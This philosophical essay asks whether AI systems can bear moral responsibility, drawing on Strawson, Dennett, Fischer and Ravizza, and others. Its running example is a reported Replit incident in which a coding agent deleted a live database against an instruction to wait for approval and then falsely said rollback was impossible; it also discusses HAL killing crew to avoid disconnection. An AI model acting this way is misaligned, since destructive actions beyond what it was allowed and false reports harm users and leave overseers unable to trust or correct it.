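# Can AI Systems Bear Moral Responsibility?

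## What does it mean to call someone, or something, morally responsible?

Someone is morally responsible for what they have done if it is fitting to praise or blame them morally for it. Philosophers have worked out the conditions for moral responsibility almost entirely by thinking about humans. Most hold that normal adults can be morally responsible and that very young children and other animals cannot. Computer systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and sometimes they do damage that a person would deserve blame for. Philosophers therefore also ask whether such a system could itself deserve blame.

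In everyday speech, "moral responsibility" can also mean an obligation. Someone who says that rich countries have a moral responsibility to help poor ones means that they ought to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets this use aside because the philosophical debate is about how a person must be related to an action for others to hold them accountable for it, not about what someone should do.

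### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit. Such agents usually run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers have usually trained the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The term "AI agent", which implies nothing about morality, refers to a system that uses such a model to work on a goal over many steps, with tools for editing files or running commands.

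Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing on the live system was supposed to change. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced a confession saying that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked at empty query results and broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. The confession included the line "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

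Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He apologised, promised an investigation and offered Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV. The company also began separating the databases its agent could experiment on from those customers depended on.

Of the two apologies for the deletion, the agent's was the more abject, but it is weak evidence of anything. Tom's Hardware noted that the agent had written an apology email earlier in the same experiment because Lemkin told it to, and that Lemkin found lies or half-truths in the email. A system that has learned from human writing can produce contrite sentences where people would write them, whether or not it grasps what it did.

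### Four things the word can mean

In 1968, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated several senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. His drinking was responsible for the wreck, although he said the winter storms were. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, and the courts held him responsible for the loss. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* labels these four senses role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

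The Replit agent clearly has causal responsibility for the data loss, since it ran the commands that caused it. But this kind of responsibility requires so little that a storm can have it too. Johnson describes a driver who fails to stop at a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Her failure to stop causes an accident, but she may not be to blame for it at all.

Role responsibility is harder to judge. It consists of the duties that come with a position, such as doctor or ship's captain. The agent had something like a position, with a job to do and an order to stop doing it. But people hold a captain to account when he neglects his duties, and it is not obvious that a coding agent has duties of that kind. It may only have a function, as a smoke alarm does. So the agent has at most a thin version of role responsibility.

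Liability is about who must pay, make amends or explain. Here Masad, not the agent, offered the refund. Someone can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, a company may owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. The legal liability of firms that make or use AI is therefore a separate question from what the agent itself deserves.

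The dispute about machines is about capacity. Lacey (2015) explains in *Responsibility without consciousness* that, for Hart, this means a person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct their own behaviour. Many current theories develop this idea as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

On Johnson's account, someone is typically blameworthy if they had the capacity to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused a harm. A night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and lets in a burglar meets all three conditions. The Replit agent caused a harm by doing what its instructions forbade. If it also had that capacity, it would look as blameworthy as the guard, but if not, it would be no more blameworthy than a toddler who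 did the same thing.

### Control, knowledge and freedom

Philosophers disagree about moral responsibility, but most accounts share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They must know, or be in a position to know, what their action may lead to. And they must be free to act as they choose.

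Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary ways. When a bus brakes hard, a standing passenger falls and breaks someone's glasses. She was part of the cause, but she had no control over where she fell. A host serves a cake with almonds in it to a guest who has never mentioned an allergy. He controlled what went into the cake but could not have known that it would harm the guest. If the guest had told him and he forgot, he could have known, and the excuse is much weaker. A cashier empties the till for a man with a gun. She knows what she is doing, but nobody blames her, because the gunman left her no reasonable choice.

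Freedom is the most disputed of the three. If it required that nothing outside the agent had fixed the action in advance, a computer program would seem to lack it. Human beings might lack it too, since earlier events and the laws of nature may fix everything people do. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free and responsible even if its actions are fully caused. On their view, the cashier is unfree because of the gun, not merely because her choices have causes. The argument that a system can't be responsible because it is only a program therefore needs a further premise, one that would not also show that no human is responsible.

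Engineers call a robot or a program autonomous when it can do complex tasks for long periods without a human stepping in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing points out that a different kind of autonomy matters for responsibility, which is acting on thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own and controlling one's behaviour. A system could have a great deal of the first kind without having any of the second.

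The three tests were written for subjects whose general fitness for blame was already settled. The Replit agent passes them only on a casual reading: its commands did the damage, its instructions told it not to make changes, and nobody coerced it. But knowing the instructions, in the sense the test requires, means understanding them, not just having the text available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* draws a related distinction between being responsible for a particular thing and having the baseline capacity that makes someone a responsible agent. We can ask whether the Replit agent was responsible for a given deletion, but asking whether it is a responsible agent at all means asking what sort of thing it is.

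### Excuses and exemptions

The philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which has shaped much of the later debate, starts from how much people care about one another's attitudes towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he writes, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will feel a resentment at the contempt that I won't feel at the accident. Philosophers now call resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another, and they rest on a demand for a certain amount of regard.

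Strawson then asks what makes resentment go away. Some pleas, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", concern the injury. Someone who accepts such a plea still regards the person who caused it as a full member of the moral community, but accepts that he did not fail to show the regard he owed on this occasion. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child" or "he's severely deluded", concern the person himself. These give the injured person reason to stop demanding that regard from him, at least for the time being. Following Gary Watson, philosophers now call pleas about the injury "excuses" and pleas about the person "exemptions".

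Strawson says that instead of resenting someone who is exempt from responsibility, people take an "objective attitude" toward him, as toward something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They can be fond of him or afraid of him, and can talk and even negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to reason or quarrel with him.

This describes what happened around the Replit agent fairly well. Lemkin did interrogate it, and had earlier got it to apologize. But he also wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and he told Nolan he had learned to challenge such a system's claims rather than rely on them. Masad's remedies were also ways of handling the agent: separate databases, better rollback, and a mode in which it could plan without changing anything.

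None of this proves that the agent was exempt. Strawson observes that people can also take the objective attitude toward normal adults, for reasons of policy or to escape the strains of involvement, though not for long. A manager may restrict an employee's database access without thinking that the employee is beyond blame. So the fact that people manage machines does not settle whether they could sensibly treat them any other way.

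The question about machines is one of exemption rather than excuse. Suppose that someone defends the agent by saying that it had lost track of the freeze, or that Replit should never have given it access to live data. Anyone who offers these as excuses already assumes that the agent is the kind of thing that could have been guilty. Saying that it panicked makes a similar assumption. "He was under great strain" asks us to set an outburst aside because the man is not usually like that, which presupposes a usual self to return to. The sceptic about machine responsibility thinks instead that the agent was never a candidate for resentment, however it behaved.

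The fit is imperfect, though, because Strawson's exempt people are human beings who would otherwise belong to the practice. A child will grow up, and a person with a delusion may recover. Anyone who claims an exemption for an adult human has to give a reason for it, whereas software starts outside the practice, and whoever wants to include it seems to have the burden of justifying that.

Philosophers also disagree about whether being held responsible can make someone responsible. On one reading of Strawson, being responsible is to be understood through the practice of holding people responsible, not as a prior fact that the practice responds to. A machine might then become responsible simply because enough people came to resent it. Critics of this reading, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, object that it would put any community's habits of blame beyond criticism, so that a society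 that blamed the insane would be making no mistake. R. Jay Wallace, who is sympathetic to starting from the practice, replies that fairness is a standard within the practice and that people can be wrong about what is fair.

Another way to keep a standard is to ask whether the emotion is accurate. Fear is accurate when its object is dangerous, so someone who is truly afraid of a harmless spider is mistaken. Gideon Rosen takes a similar view of resentment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility. He holds that resentment contains thoughts, such as that the other person acted with an objectionable pattern of concern, and that it is appropriate when those thoughts are true. On this view, Lemkin's anger at the agent could have been real and intense but still mistaken, if the agent had no pattern of concern to object to. How often people get angry at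 software doesn't show whether their anger is appropriate.

### Agents and patients

Writers on technology sometimes use "agent" for the person or thing that performs an action and "patient" for the person or thing it affects. In this thin sense, the Replit system was an agent and the database was its patient. Moral philosophers mean more by both words. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold to moral demands. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, one whose interests count morally. A database can't be wronged, so if the deletion wronged anyone, it was Lemkin or the people who depended on the records.

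Normal adults are both moral agents and moral patients. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and most people think the same of a dog. It is much less clear whether anything could be an agent without being a patient, since no familiar creature is like that, though machines are the obvious candidates. Whether an AI system is a patient doesn't settle whether it is an agent, or vice versa. Someone may think that an AI system can suffer but is never to blame, which is roughly how people think of dogs.

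### One kind of responsibility or three?

There may be more than one kind of responsibility, though so far the word has stood for a single status that a being either has or lacks. Watson argued in 1996 that an act can be attributable to someone, because it shows what they value, even when it would be unfair to hold them to account for it. He was concerned about people whose terrible upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards that others apply to them. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes the three kinds of responsibility named in its title.

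Attributability means an act or attitude expresses who the agent is. Shoemaker's example is a mother who judges her son, a serial killer, worthless but cannot stop caring about him. He thinks she could offer no reasons for caring, yet her care reveals something deep about her. Answerability means others can properly ask the agent why it acted as it did and judge it by its reasons. Accountability means others can fairly blame or sanction the agent for flouting a demand.

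To show that answerability differs from accountability, Shoemaker describes a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George ignores Martha's hints and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In the other, she finds out that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. On Shoemaker's view, Martha holds George answerable when she is disappointed in him and accountable when she is furious.

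Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. She changes the first story so that Martha finally loses patience and tells George, with evident resentment, that she does not like carnations. On Shoemaker's view, Martha now seems to be holding him accountable. But George has done the same thing in both versions, so Smith concludes that his responsibility cannot have changed in kind. She thinks the affairs simply reveal a worse failing. She also argues that attributability without answerability would include too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder shapes a person's motives deeply, but people do not call a sufferer cowardly for being unable to leave the house. Smith thinks this is because they do not regard the sufferer as answerable for it.

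Smith's argument about George is convincing as far as it goes, but George has all the relevant capacities in both stories, and the argument does not rule out beings quite unlike him. Shoemaker is partly interested in agents at the edges of the practice. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of his later book of that name, the three kinds of responsibility involve assessing character, judgment and regard for others, and an agent may be open to one assessment but not another. A machine could therefore be responsible in part if Shoemaker is right, whereas on Smith's view everything depends on whether it can answer for itself.

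Language models now complicate this, because they reply when people ask them for reasons. Smith distinguishes "why" questions that ask for an explanation from those that ask for a justification. "Why are you so short?" can only ask for an explanation, since nobody can justify their height, while "Why did you lie to me?" normally demands a justification. An engineer who asks a coding agent why it deleted a database may want only an explanation, such as which query came back empty and which check was missing. The agent would be answerable only if it had taken something as a reason for deleting the data, so that it made sense to demand that it defend that judgment. A fluent answer afterwards does not establish that it had, and its statements about its own situation could be false, as the Replit agent's claim about the rollback was.

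### Two questions

Whether a machine could be morally responsible in one or all of these senses depends on what capacities responsibility requires and whether software can have them.

A separate question is how urgently we need to know whether a machine could deserve blame. After a coding agent deleted his data, a user named Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from "mistakes I made". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set which actions need their permission, and some let the agent decide more for itself to save time. When a person has made a choice like that, we can hold them responsible without deciding whether the machine is responsible too. This is part of why some ethicists would put near-term ethics, the study of moral problems raised by AI systems in use now or soon to be, ahead of the question of machine blame. How long that question can wait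 depends on how soon a machine that deserves blame might exist.

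## What is the case that a machine could be responsible?

Philosophers who defend machine responsibility mostly argue about what is possible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, sorts current views into two camps. Accommodating views hold that an AI system could in principle have the capacities for moral agency if its organisation were complex enough, and sceptical views hold that current systems lack them. These views can be compatible, since someone can agree with *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that responsibility for language models stays with the people and institutions behind them, and still think that a later machine could deserve blame.

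Different philosophers have defended different parts of the case, but the parts fit together into one argument:

1. A computer can make decisions, because we can explain its behaviour by what it believes and what it aims at.
2. A computer could also examine and revise its own beliefs and aims.
3. A computer could recognise moral reasons and act differently when they differ.
4. The fact that causes fix everything a computer does would not excuse it.
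5. Anything with these abilities is a fitting target of moral praise and blame, whatever it is made of.

If all this is true, a computer could be morally responsible. The claim about causes is the easiest to defend, and the claim that these abilities are enough for responsibility is the hardest.

### Choosing without regret

In a 1985 article in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, William Bechtel defended the idea that computers make decisions. A common objection was that a computer only shuffles symbols that mean something to us but nothing to it. Philosophers call the missing feature intentionality, a term for a thought or symbol being about something, as a belief can be about the weather, rather than for doing something on purpose. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, Bechtel thought that a computer could have intentionality and therefore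 be responsible for its decisions. Even if the decisions were the computer's own, he thought humans would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility".

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn concluded in 1992 that a computer could not be morally responsible, relying on John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, following a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. Some of his critics reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

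But even if Bechtel is right about intentionality, moral responsibility does not follow from it. A dog's bark may be about the postman, yet we don't hold the dog morally responsible for barking.

John Snapper, writing in the same volume of the journal, considered well-designed computers that work properly and still make errors. He argued that such a computer can choose deliberately, even though a programmer wrote its program. But he thought it could not have the right attitude to its choice, such as regret. Drawing on Aristotle, he concluded that its decisions are not voluntary and that it is not morally responsible for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he proposed that courts hold computers liable for the damage in civil but not criminal law, and that something like malpractice insurance pay the victims. Rising premiums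 would then give people a motive to improve the systems.

Blame probably does not require regret. A swindler who never regrets his frauds is no less to blame for them, and many people would say he is worse. Snapper could answer that the swindler is at least able to feel regret, whereas a computer is not. But he would then need to explain why that ability matters. Perhaps someone who could never feel regret could not recognise that they had done wrong. In that case the real requirement is the ability to recognise wrongdoing, which may not depend on feeling.

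### Deep Blue and HAL

Daniel Dennett makes a similar point about the law in "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" (1997), which the MIT Press Reader republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). A murder conviction requires a guilty mind, which depends on purpose, belief or negligence rather than on feeling guilty. Courts do not treat killers more leniently for being cold-blooded. Star Trek's Spock, who supposedly has no emotions, would meet the requirement, and Dennett thinks many computer programs already have similarly emotionless purposes and beliefs.

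Dennett's argument depends on what he calls the intentional stance. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could in principle trace the current through its circuits or work through its code line by line. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the best move given both. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it.

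Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was fiercely attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move that Dennett says no grandmaster watching would have dared to consider. He thinks Deep Blue deserves the credit for the win, rather than its designers, because they did not find the winning moves. Kasparov also had teachers, but nobody credits them with winning his games.

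This is a good reason not to give the programmers all the credit. But credit for a chess game is not moral praise, and Dennett does not claim it is. Deep Blue could do nothing morally wrong, since cheating was not among its options. By contrast, we might blame a human grandmaster for winning if he could have saved a life by losing on purpose.

To face choices of that kind, a computer would need to know much more about the world. Dennett thought the only practical way to get this knowledge was years of learning in a body, and he backed Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from text. The computer would also need higher-order states, such as beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett called these "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility". Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because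 its designers had programmed it to. It could not examine or criticise the way it searched.

An agent with higher-order states can notice its own bad habits and correct them. It can also deceive itself and others. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the crew and then assures the survivor of its enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett remarks that a being capable of giving such an assurance sincerely must also be capable of giving it insincerely.

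In a 1996 draft, also called *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett considers what a defence lawyer might say for HAL. The stress of the mission may have driven it mad. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, depending on whether HAL could still think for itself and be "moved by reasons". Or it may have acted under duress, because the astronauts were planning to disconnect it. Dennett would argue that disconnecting HAL was assault and not murder, since the astronauts would only remove memory boxes that could be put back, but HAL may not have understood that. Duress is the most interesting plea here because it is an excuse and not an exemption, so it assumes that HAL is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

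But these pleas make sense partly because Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, had already decided what HAL was like. He describes HAL's inner conflict as he might describe a human character's. People would disagree about whether a real machine had any inner conflict. The intentional stance does not settle this for a sceptic, because it attributes beliefs to a system whenever doing so is useful, and it applies the same easy test to beliefs about beliefs. Dennett would say that there is no deeper fact about human beliefs either.

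We can avoid some of this dispute by asking whether a machine can notice that its method keeps failing in the same way, and change it. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), suggest a harder test. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly all his beliefs, and becomes a peace activist. The story is plausible for a man, but they wonder whether we can even imagine it for a robot. They leave the question open, though they note that roboticists have claimed to be able to build nearly every capacity that philosophers have said robots lack. The test is fair because a chess program could get much better at finding flaws in its own search without ever evaluating whether winning was worthwhile.

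### The guide dog

John Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006) proposes three tests for moral agency. First, the robot must be autonomous in the engineer's sense, meaning that nobody is directly controlling it. This excludes remotely operated machines, which for Sullins include NASA's Mars rovers. Second, its behaviour must be intentional, by which he means complex enough that we have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Third, it must be in a position of responsibility, meaning that we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to someone. A robot nurse that looked after patients on its own might pass all three tests. Its belief that it ought to care for them could be "merely apparent", as long as it guided what the robot did.

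A trained dog comes close to passing too. Sullins himself compares robots with guide dogs, which he counts as a technology because humans have bred and trained them for human ends. No one controls a guide dog remotely. Trainers teach these dogs to disobey an order to walk into traffic, and when a dog refuses, the natural explanation is that it means to keep its owner safe. Its owner also depends on it to do its job. Yet if it led its owner into the road, few people would think it deserved moral blame.

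Sullins accepts a good part of this. He thinks a good guide dog is itself praiseworthy and possibly has some meagre responsibilities. Until robots are much more capable, he says, we should treat them rather like guard dogs, whose owners bear most of the praise or blame. He builds on the work of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that dogs are moral agents whom we can hold accountable but not responsible. Being accountable in their sense is much less than being open to fair blame, because it means only that we can correct or punish the dog, just as we can modify or delete a program.

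He could say that the dog fails the last test because it does not understand its role, since he expects a robot nurse to understand its place in the health care system. But then a merely apparent belief in its duties would not be enough for the robot either. Semler (2025), who also thinks that a machine could be a moral agent, describes accounts like this one as highly revisionary in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. The dog example shows why, since these accounts make it easier for a robot to be a moral agent mainly by making moral agency matter less.

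Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, objects to comparing robots with trained dogs because a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it, while engineers create a robot's entire nature. This objection is about where a machine's abilities come from, not which ones it has.

### A loan and a changed set of reasons

The dog seems unable to understand moral reasons as reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of that ability. As a first approximation, they say in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012) that someone has the control that responsibility requires when the action comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the process the same, change the reasons, and ask what would happen.

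Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity to reasons (recognising them) than reactivity (acting differently because of them). The process has to recognise reasons regularly and in a pattern that makes sense, and some of those reasons have to be moral. But it need only be weakly reactive, meaning that at least one good reason to act differently, moral or not, would have led the agent to do so.

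This imbalance makes sense because people often see why they should not do something and do it anyway. If responsibility required acting on every reason one recognised, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be to blame.

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. A widow applies to borrow £40,000 against her house. Her income is steady, the house is worth far more than the debt, and the system approves the loan. Now suppose a note in her file says that her son has been pressing her to borrow the money for him, and that she is afraid of him. The loan is just as safe for the bank, but there is now a strong moral reason not to make it.

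A simple scoring program adds up points for income, debts and past payments. It has no input for the note, so it approves the loan again. It would have refused if her income had been half as much, so its decisions do depend on some facts. But it cannot recognise the moral reason, and on this account that rules it out as a candidate for blame.

A more capable system might read the whole file, treat the son's pressure as a reason against lending, and refuse. Another might recognise the same reason but approve the loan because it is profitable, although it would have refused if a regulator had been likely to fine the bank. Like a greedy loan officer, this system recognised the moral reason and could have acted differently, though only for a selfish reason. If it were regularly receptive to reasons in this way, and if the mechanism counted as its own, it would be responsible for the loan. It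 would be as much a moral agent as the system that refused, even though it did the wrong thing.

Semler divides the ability further, into three parts. A moral agent has to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision accordingly. A system that filed the note under "family circumstances" but gave it no weight would have done only the first.

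The system that refused may simply have been following a rule against lending to people whose relatives are pressing them. We can check by changing the reasons in a way nobody planned for. Suppose the widow has no son, but a man she met online has convinced her that they are engaged and that he needs the money. If the system understood what was wrong in the original case, it should recognize the problem here too. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which includes this ability as well as the abilities to follow someone's explanation of why an act is wrong and to give one in one's own words. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires felt experience, but many philosophers disagree.

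The requirement of weak reactivity is easier to attack. A system might recognise the pressure on every frightened applicant, approve all their loans, and stop only if the fine were a billion pounds. It would then be weakly reactive, because there is one reason to which it would react. That might be enough for a person, since someone who would stop to avoid that fine is evidently able to stop. But a programmer can write a single exception into software, and that exception may be no evidence of what else the software can do. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much stronger and more regular responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza ask for, and this argument seems even more convincing for machines than for people.

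### Only following causes

The system that approved the widow's loan could not have done anything else, given its program and the file. Some critics think this means it cannot be responsible. Selmer Bringsjord illustrates the argument with a laboratory robot called PERI, which holds a globe. Dropping the globe represents a bad act, and holding on to it a good one. PERI's program, which people wrote, determines which it does. Adding a random factor might surprise the programmers, but then chance would determine what happened, and PERI still would not have chosen it.

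Sullins, who describes the experiment, replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program human beings too, so if Bringsjord is right about PERI, we are not moral agents either. The argument therefore proves more than Bringsjord wants, but someone could accept the result and say that nobody is responsible for anything.

Compatibilists try to avoid this by explaining which kind of control matters. Fischer and Ravizza propose guidance control, which does not require that the agent could have done otherwise. In an example from John Locke, a man stays in a room because he enjoys the company, not knowing that someone has locked the door. He could not have left, but that is not why he stayed. Guidance control depends on how an action came about, so if the loan system approved the loan through a process that was responsive to reasons, the fact that the process had causes is no excuse.

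In *My Way Precis*, Fischer says he thinks our status as responsible agents should not depend on what theoretical physicists work out. If they announced tomorrow that earlier events fix everything people do, we would hardly stop blaming muggers. If people can be responsible even when earlier events fix what they do, then being fully caused cannot disqualify a machine.

This removes the objection only for people who accept compatibilism. Someone who believes that human choices are outside the causal order can consistently deny that a machine's are. Some accounts of free will also still require alternatives. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), an agent has free will if it can act on intentions, has more than one option to choose from, and controls what it does. On this account, moral responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition.

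On Fischer and Ravizza's account, guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, as *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* points out. A critic can therefore set aside the objection about causes and argue that the mechanism isn't the machine's own because engineers designed it.

### The parallel with corporations

People already blame some things that are not human. When a company hides the dangers of a product, we may be angry with the company as well as with its managers. The philosopher Christian List has used corporations as a model for thinking about AI. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit give three conditions a group must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, have the ability and the relevant evidence to judge what is at stake, and have the control needed to choose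 between the options.

A group may make judgments over and above those of its members, although this isn't obvious. Suppose three directors have agreed to recall a heater if it has a fault and a fault of that kind is dangerous. Alice believes both things. Ben believes there is a fault but thinks it is harmless. Carol thinks such a fault would be dangerous but believes the heater doesn't have it. Each point has the support of two directors, so if the board votes on the points separately, it will recall the heater, although only Alice thinks it should. To explain the recall, we have to look at what the board as a body had accepted.

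An AI system in charge of recalls could meet List and Pettit's conditions in a similar way. Its choice would matter morally, because a faulty heater can burn a house down. It would have to be able to judge from test reports and complaints that leaving the heater on sale was wrong. Its decision would also have to determine whether the recall went ahead, so a system that only advised the directors would probably lack the necessary control. The most demanding condition is being able to judge that something is wrong, which takes much the same ability as recognising the moral reason in the widow's file.

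The obvious reply is that corporations are full of people. Semler grants that a corporation's members are conscious, so someone who thinks that moral agency requires consciousness can say that the members supply it. When the board discusses the heater, everyone in the room knows what it is like to be burned. There may be nobody like that in the AI system. The example of corporations therefore shows, at most, that we can properly blame something with no experiences of its own if it has conscious members.

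Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that groups are responsible in their own right, but their reason does not fully apply to machines. A group gets its purposes from its members and can act only through them, so it always remains under their control. A robot gets its abilities from engineers, but at some point it begins to act without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that its engineered history may still undermine its responsibility. A corporation's members strengthen the case for its responsibility because they can understand the harm it does, but they also weaken the case because they control what it does. A machine might act without such control. Whether it could be responsible without people inside it to understand harm depends on whether that understanding requires felt experience.

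## Must a responsible agent be conscious?

Many philosophers think that understanding harm requires felt experience, so a being without it could not be morally responsible. If they are right, a machine without felt experience could reason about a widow's loan application as well as any bank manager and still not be to blame for approving it, even if the loan harmed her.

"Conscious" can mean two things here. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the pain of touching a hot stove. A state is access conscious if its content is available to other processes, such as memory and reasoning. The person who touched the stove also knows that it is hot, remembers this, and warns other people. A machine could presumably do all of that without feeling pain.

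The consciousness requirement is the claim that only a being capable of phenomenal consciousness can be a moral agent. Semler rejects this claim but accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness. That is a much smaller obstacle for machines, since a loan system that reads the note in the widow's file and uses it in its decision already has something like access consciousness.

The requirement is that an agent be capable of consciousness, not that it be conscious of each thing it does. Drivers often brake without noticing, and someone who drives like this can still be to blame for hitting a cyclist. The requirement also doesn't imply that consciousness is enough for responsibility. A dog feels pain, but few people think it is a moral agent.

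### Why feeling might be necessary

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), starts from two conditions that he takes to be widely accepted. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires moral concepts and a grasp of basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It also requires recognizing which facts make a principle relevant and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. Someone who knows that murder is wrong must be able to tell that the rule covers setting a person on fire.

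Himma admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it. He argues that it is rational to praise or censure only a being that can feel something like pride or shame. This may be true when we express praise or censure to someone in the hope of affecting them, but it is less clear that a being must be capable of these feelings to deserve praise or censure. We can blame a man who died before anyone discovered his crime, although he will never hear us. Himma could reply that the man was capable of shame when he acted, but he would then need to explain why that capacity mattered to what the man did, and not just to how the man would have responded to criticism.

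*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to human beings but have no experiences. Such a zombie cries at sad films and complains about the cold, but feels neither sad nor cold. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are already moral zombies of a limited kind, because they make decisions that help and harm people and there is no good evidence that they feel anything.

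Véliz argues that beings that do not feel cannot value anything, and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to step off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie does. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She thinks a reason has to matter to the one who acts on it. A machine that felt nothing might have a list of "values" with numerical weights, but nothing on the list would matter to it. Her argument follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some passion is needed.

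Véliz requires sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, which is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. A being that saw colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious but fail her test. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have been in pain for other reasons.

Some of her other examples are less helpful. A chess program cannot take up philanthropy, and an algorithm that finds customers for worthless college courses does not wonder whether it should do so. These systems lack feelings, but they also cannot think about their work in general terms, so the examples don't show whether they would need feelings to be responsible or only a wider range of thoughts.

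Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot make moral judgments, because no set of rules captures morality and so nobody could program moral deliberation. According to Semler, they also found it plausible that a moral judgment must have a felt quality. Véliz agrees that no set of rules captures morality. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but then it would never vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations but would soon need others.

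Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. She seems right. A conscious robot that worked through the same list of rules would make the same mistake about vaccinations, and developers now train language models on examples instead of writing rules for them.

The 2015 paper also discusses acting for the right reasons, a point that is harder to dismiss. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that someone deserves moral praise for doing the right thing only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because the customer is counting it deserves no moral praise. If a robot has no reasons of its own, it deserves no moral praise for its good deeds either.

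But having reasons may not require feelings. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, say it is plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that humans need to make moral decisions. Even if humans cannot make these decisions without empathy, some other kind of agent might be able to.

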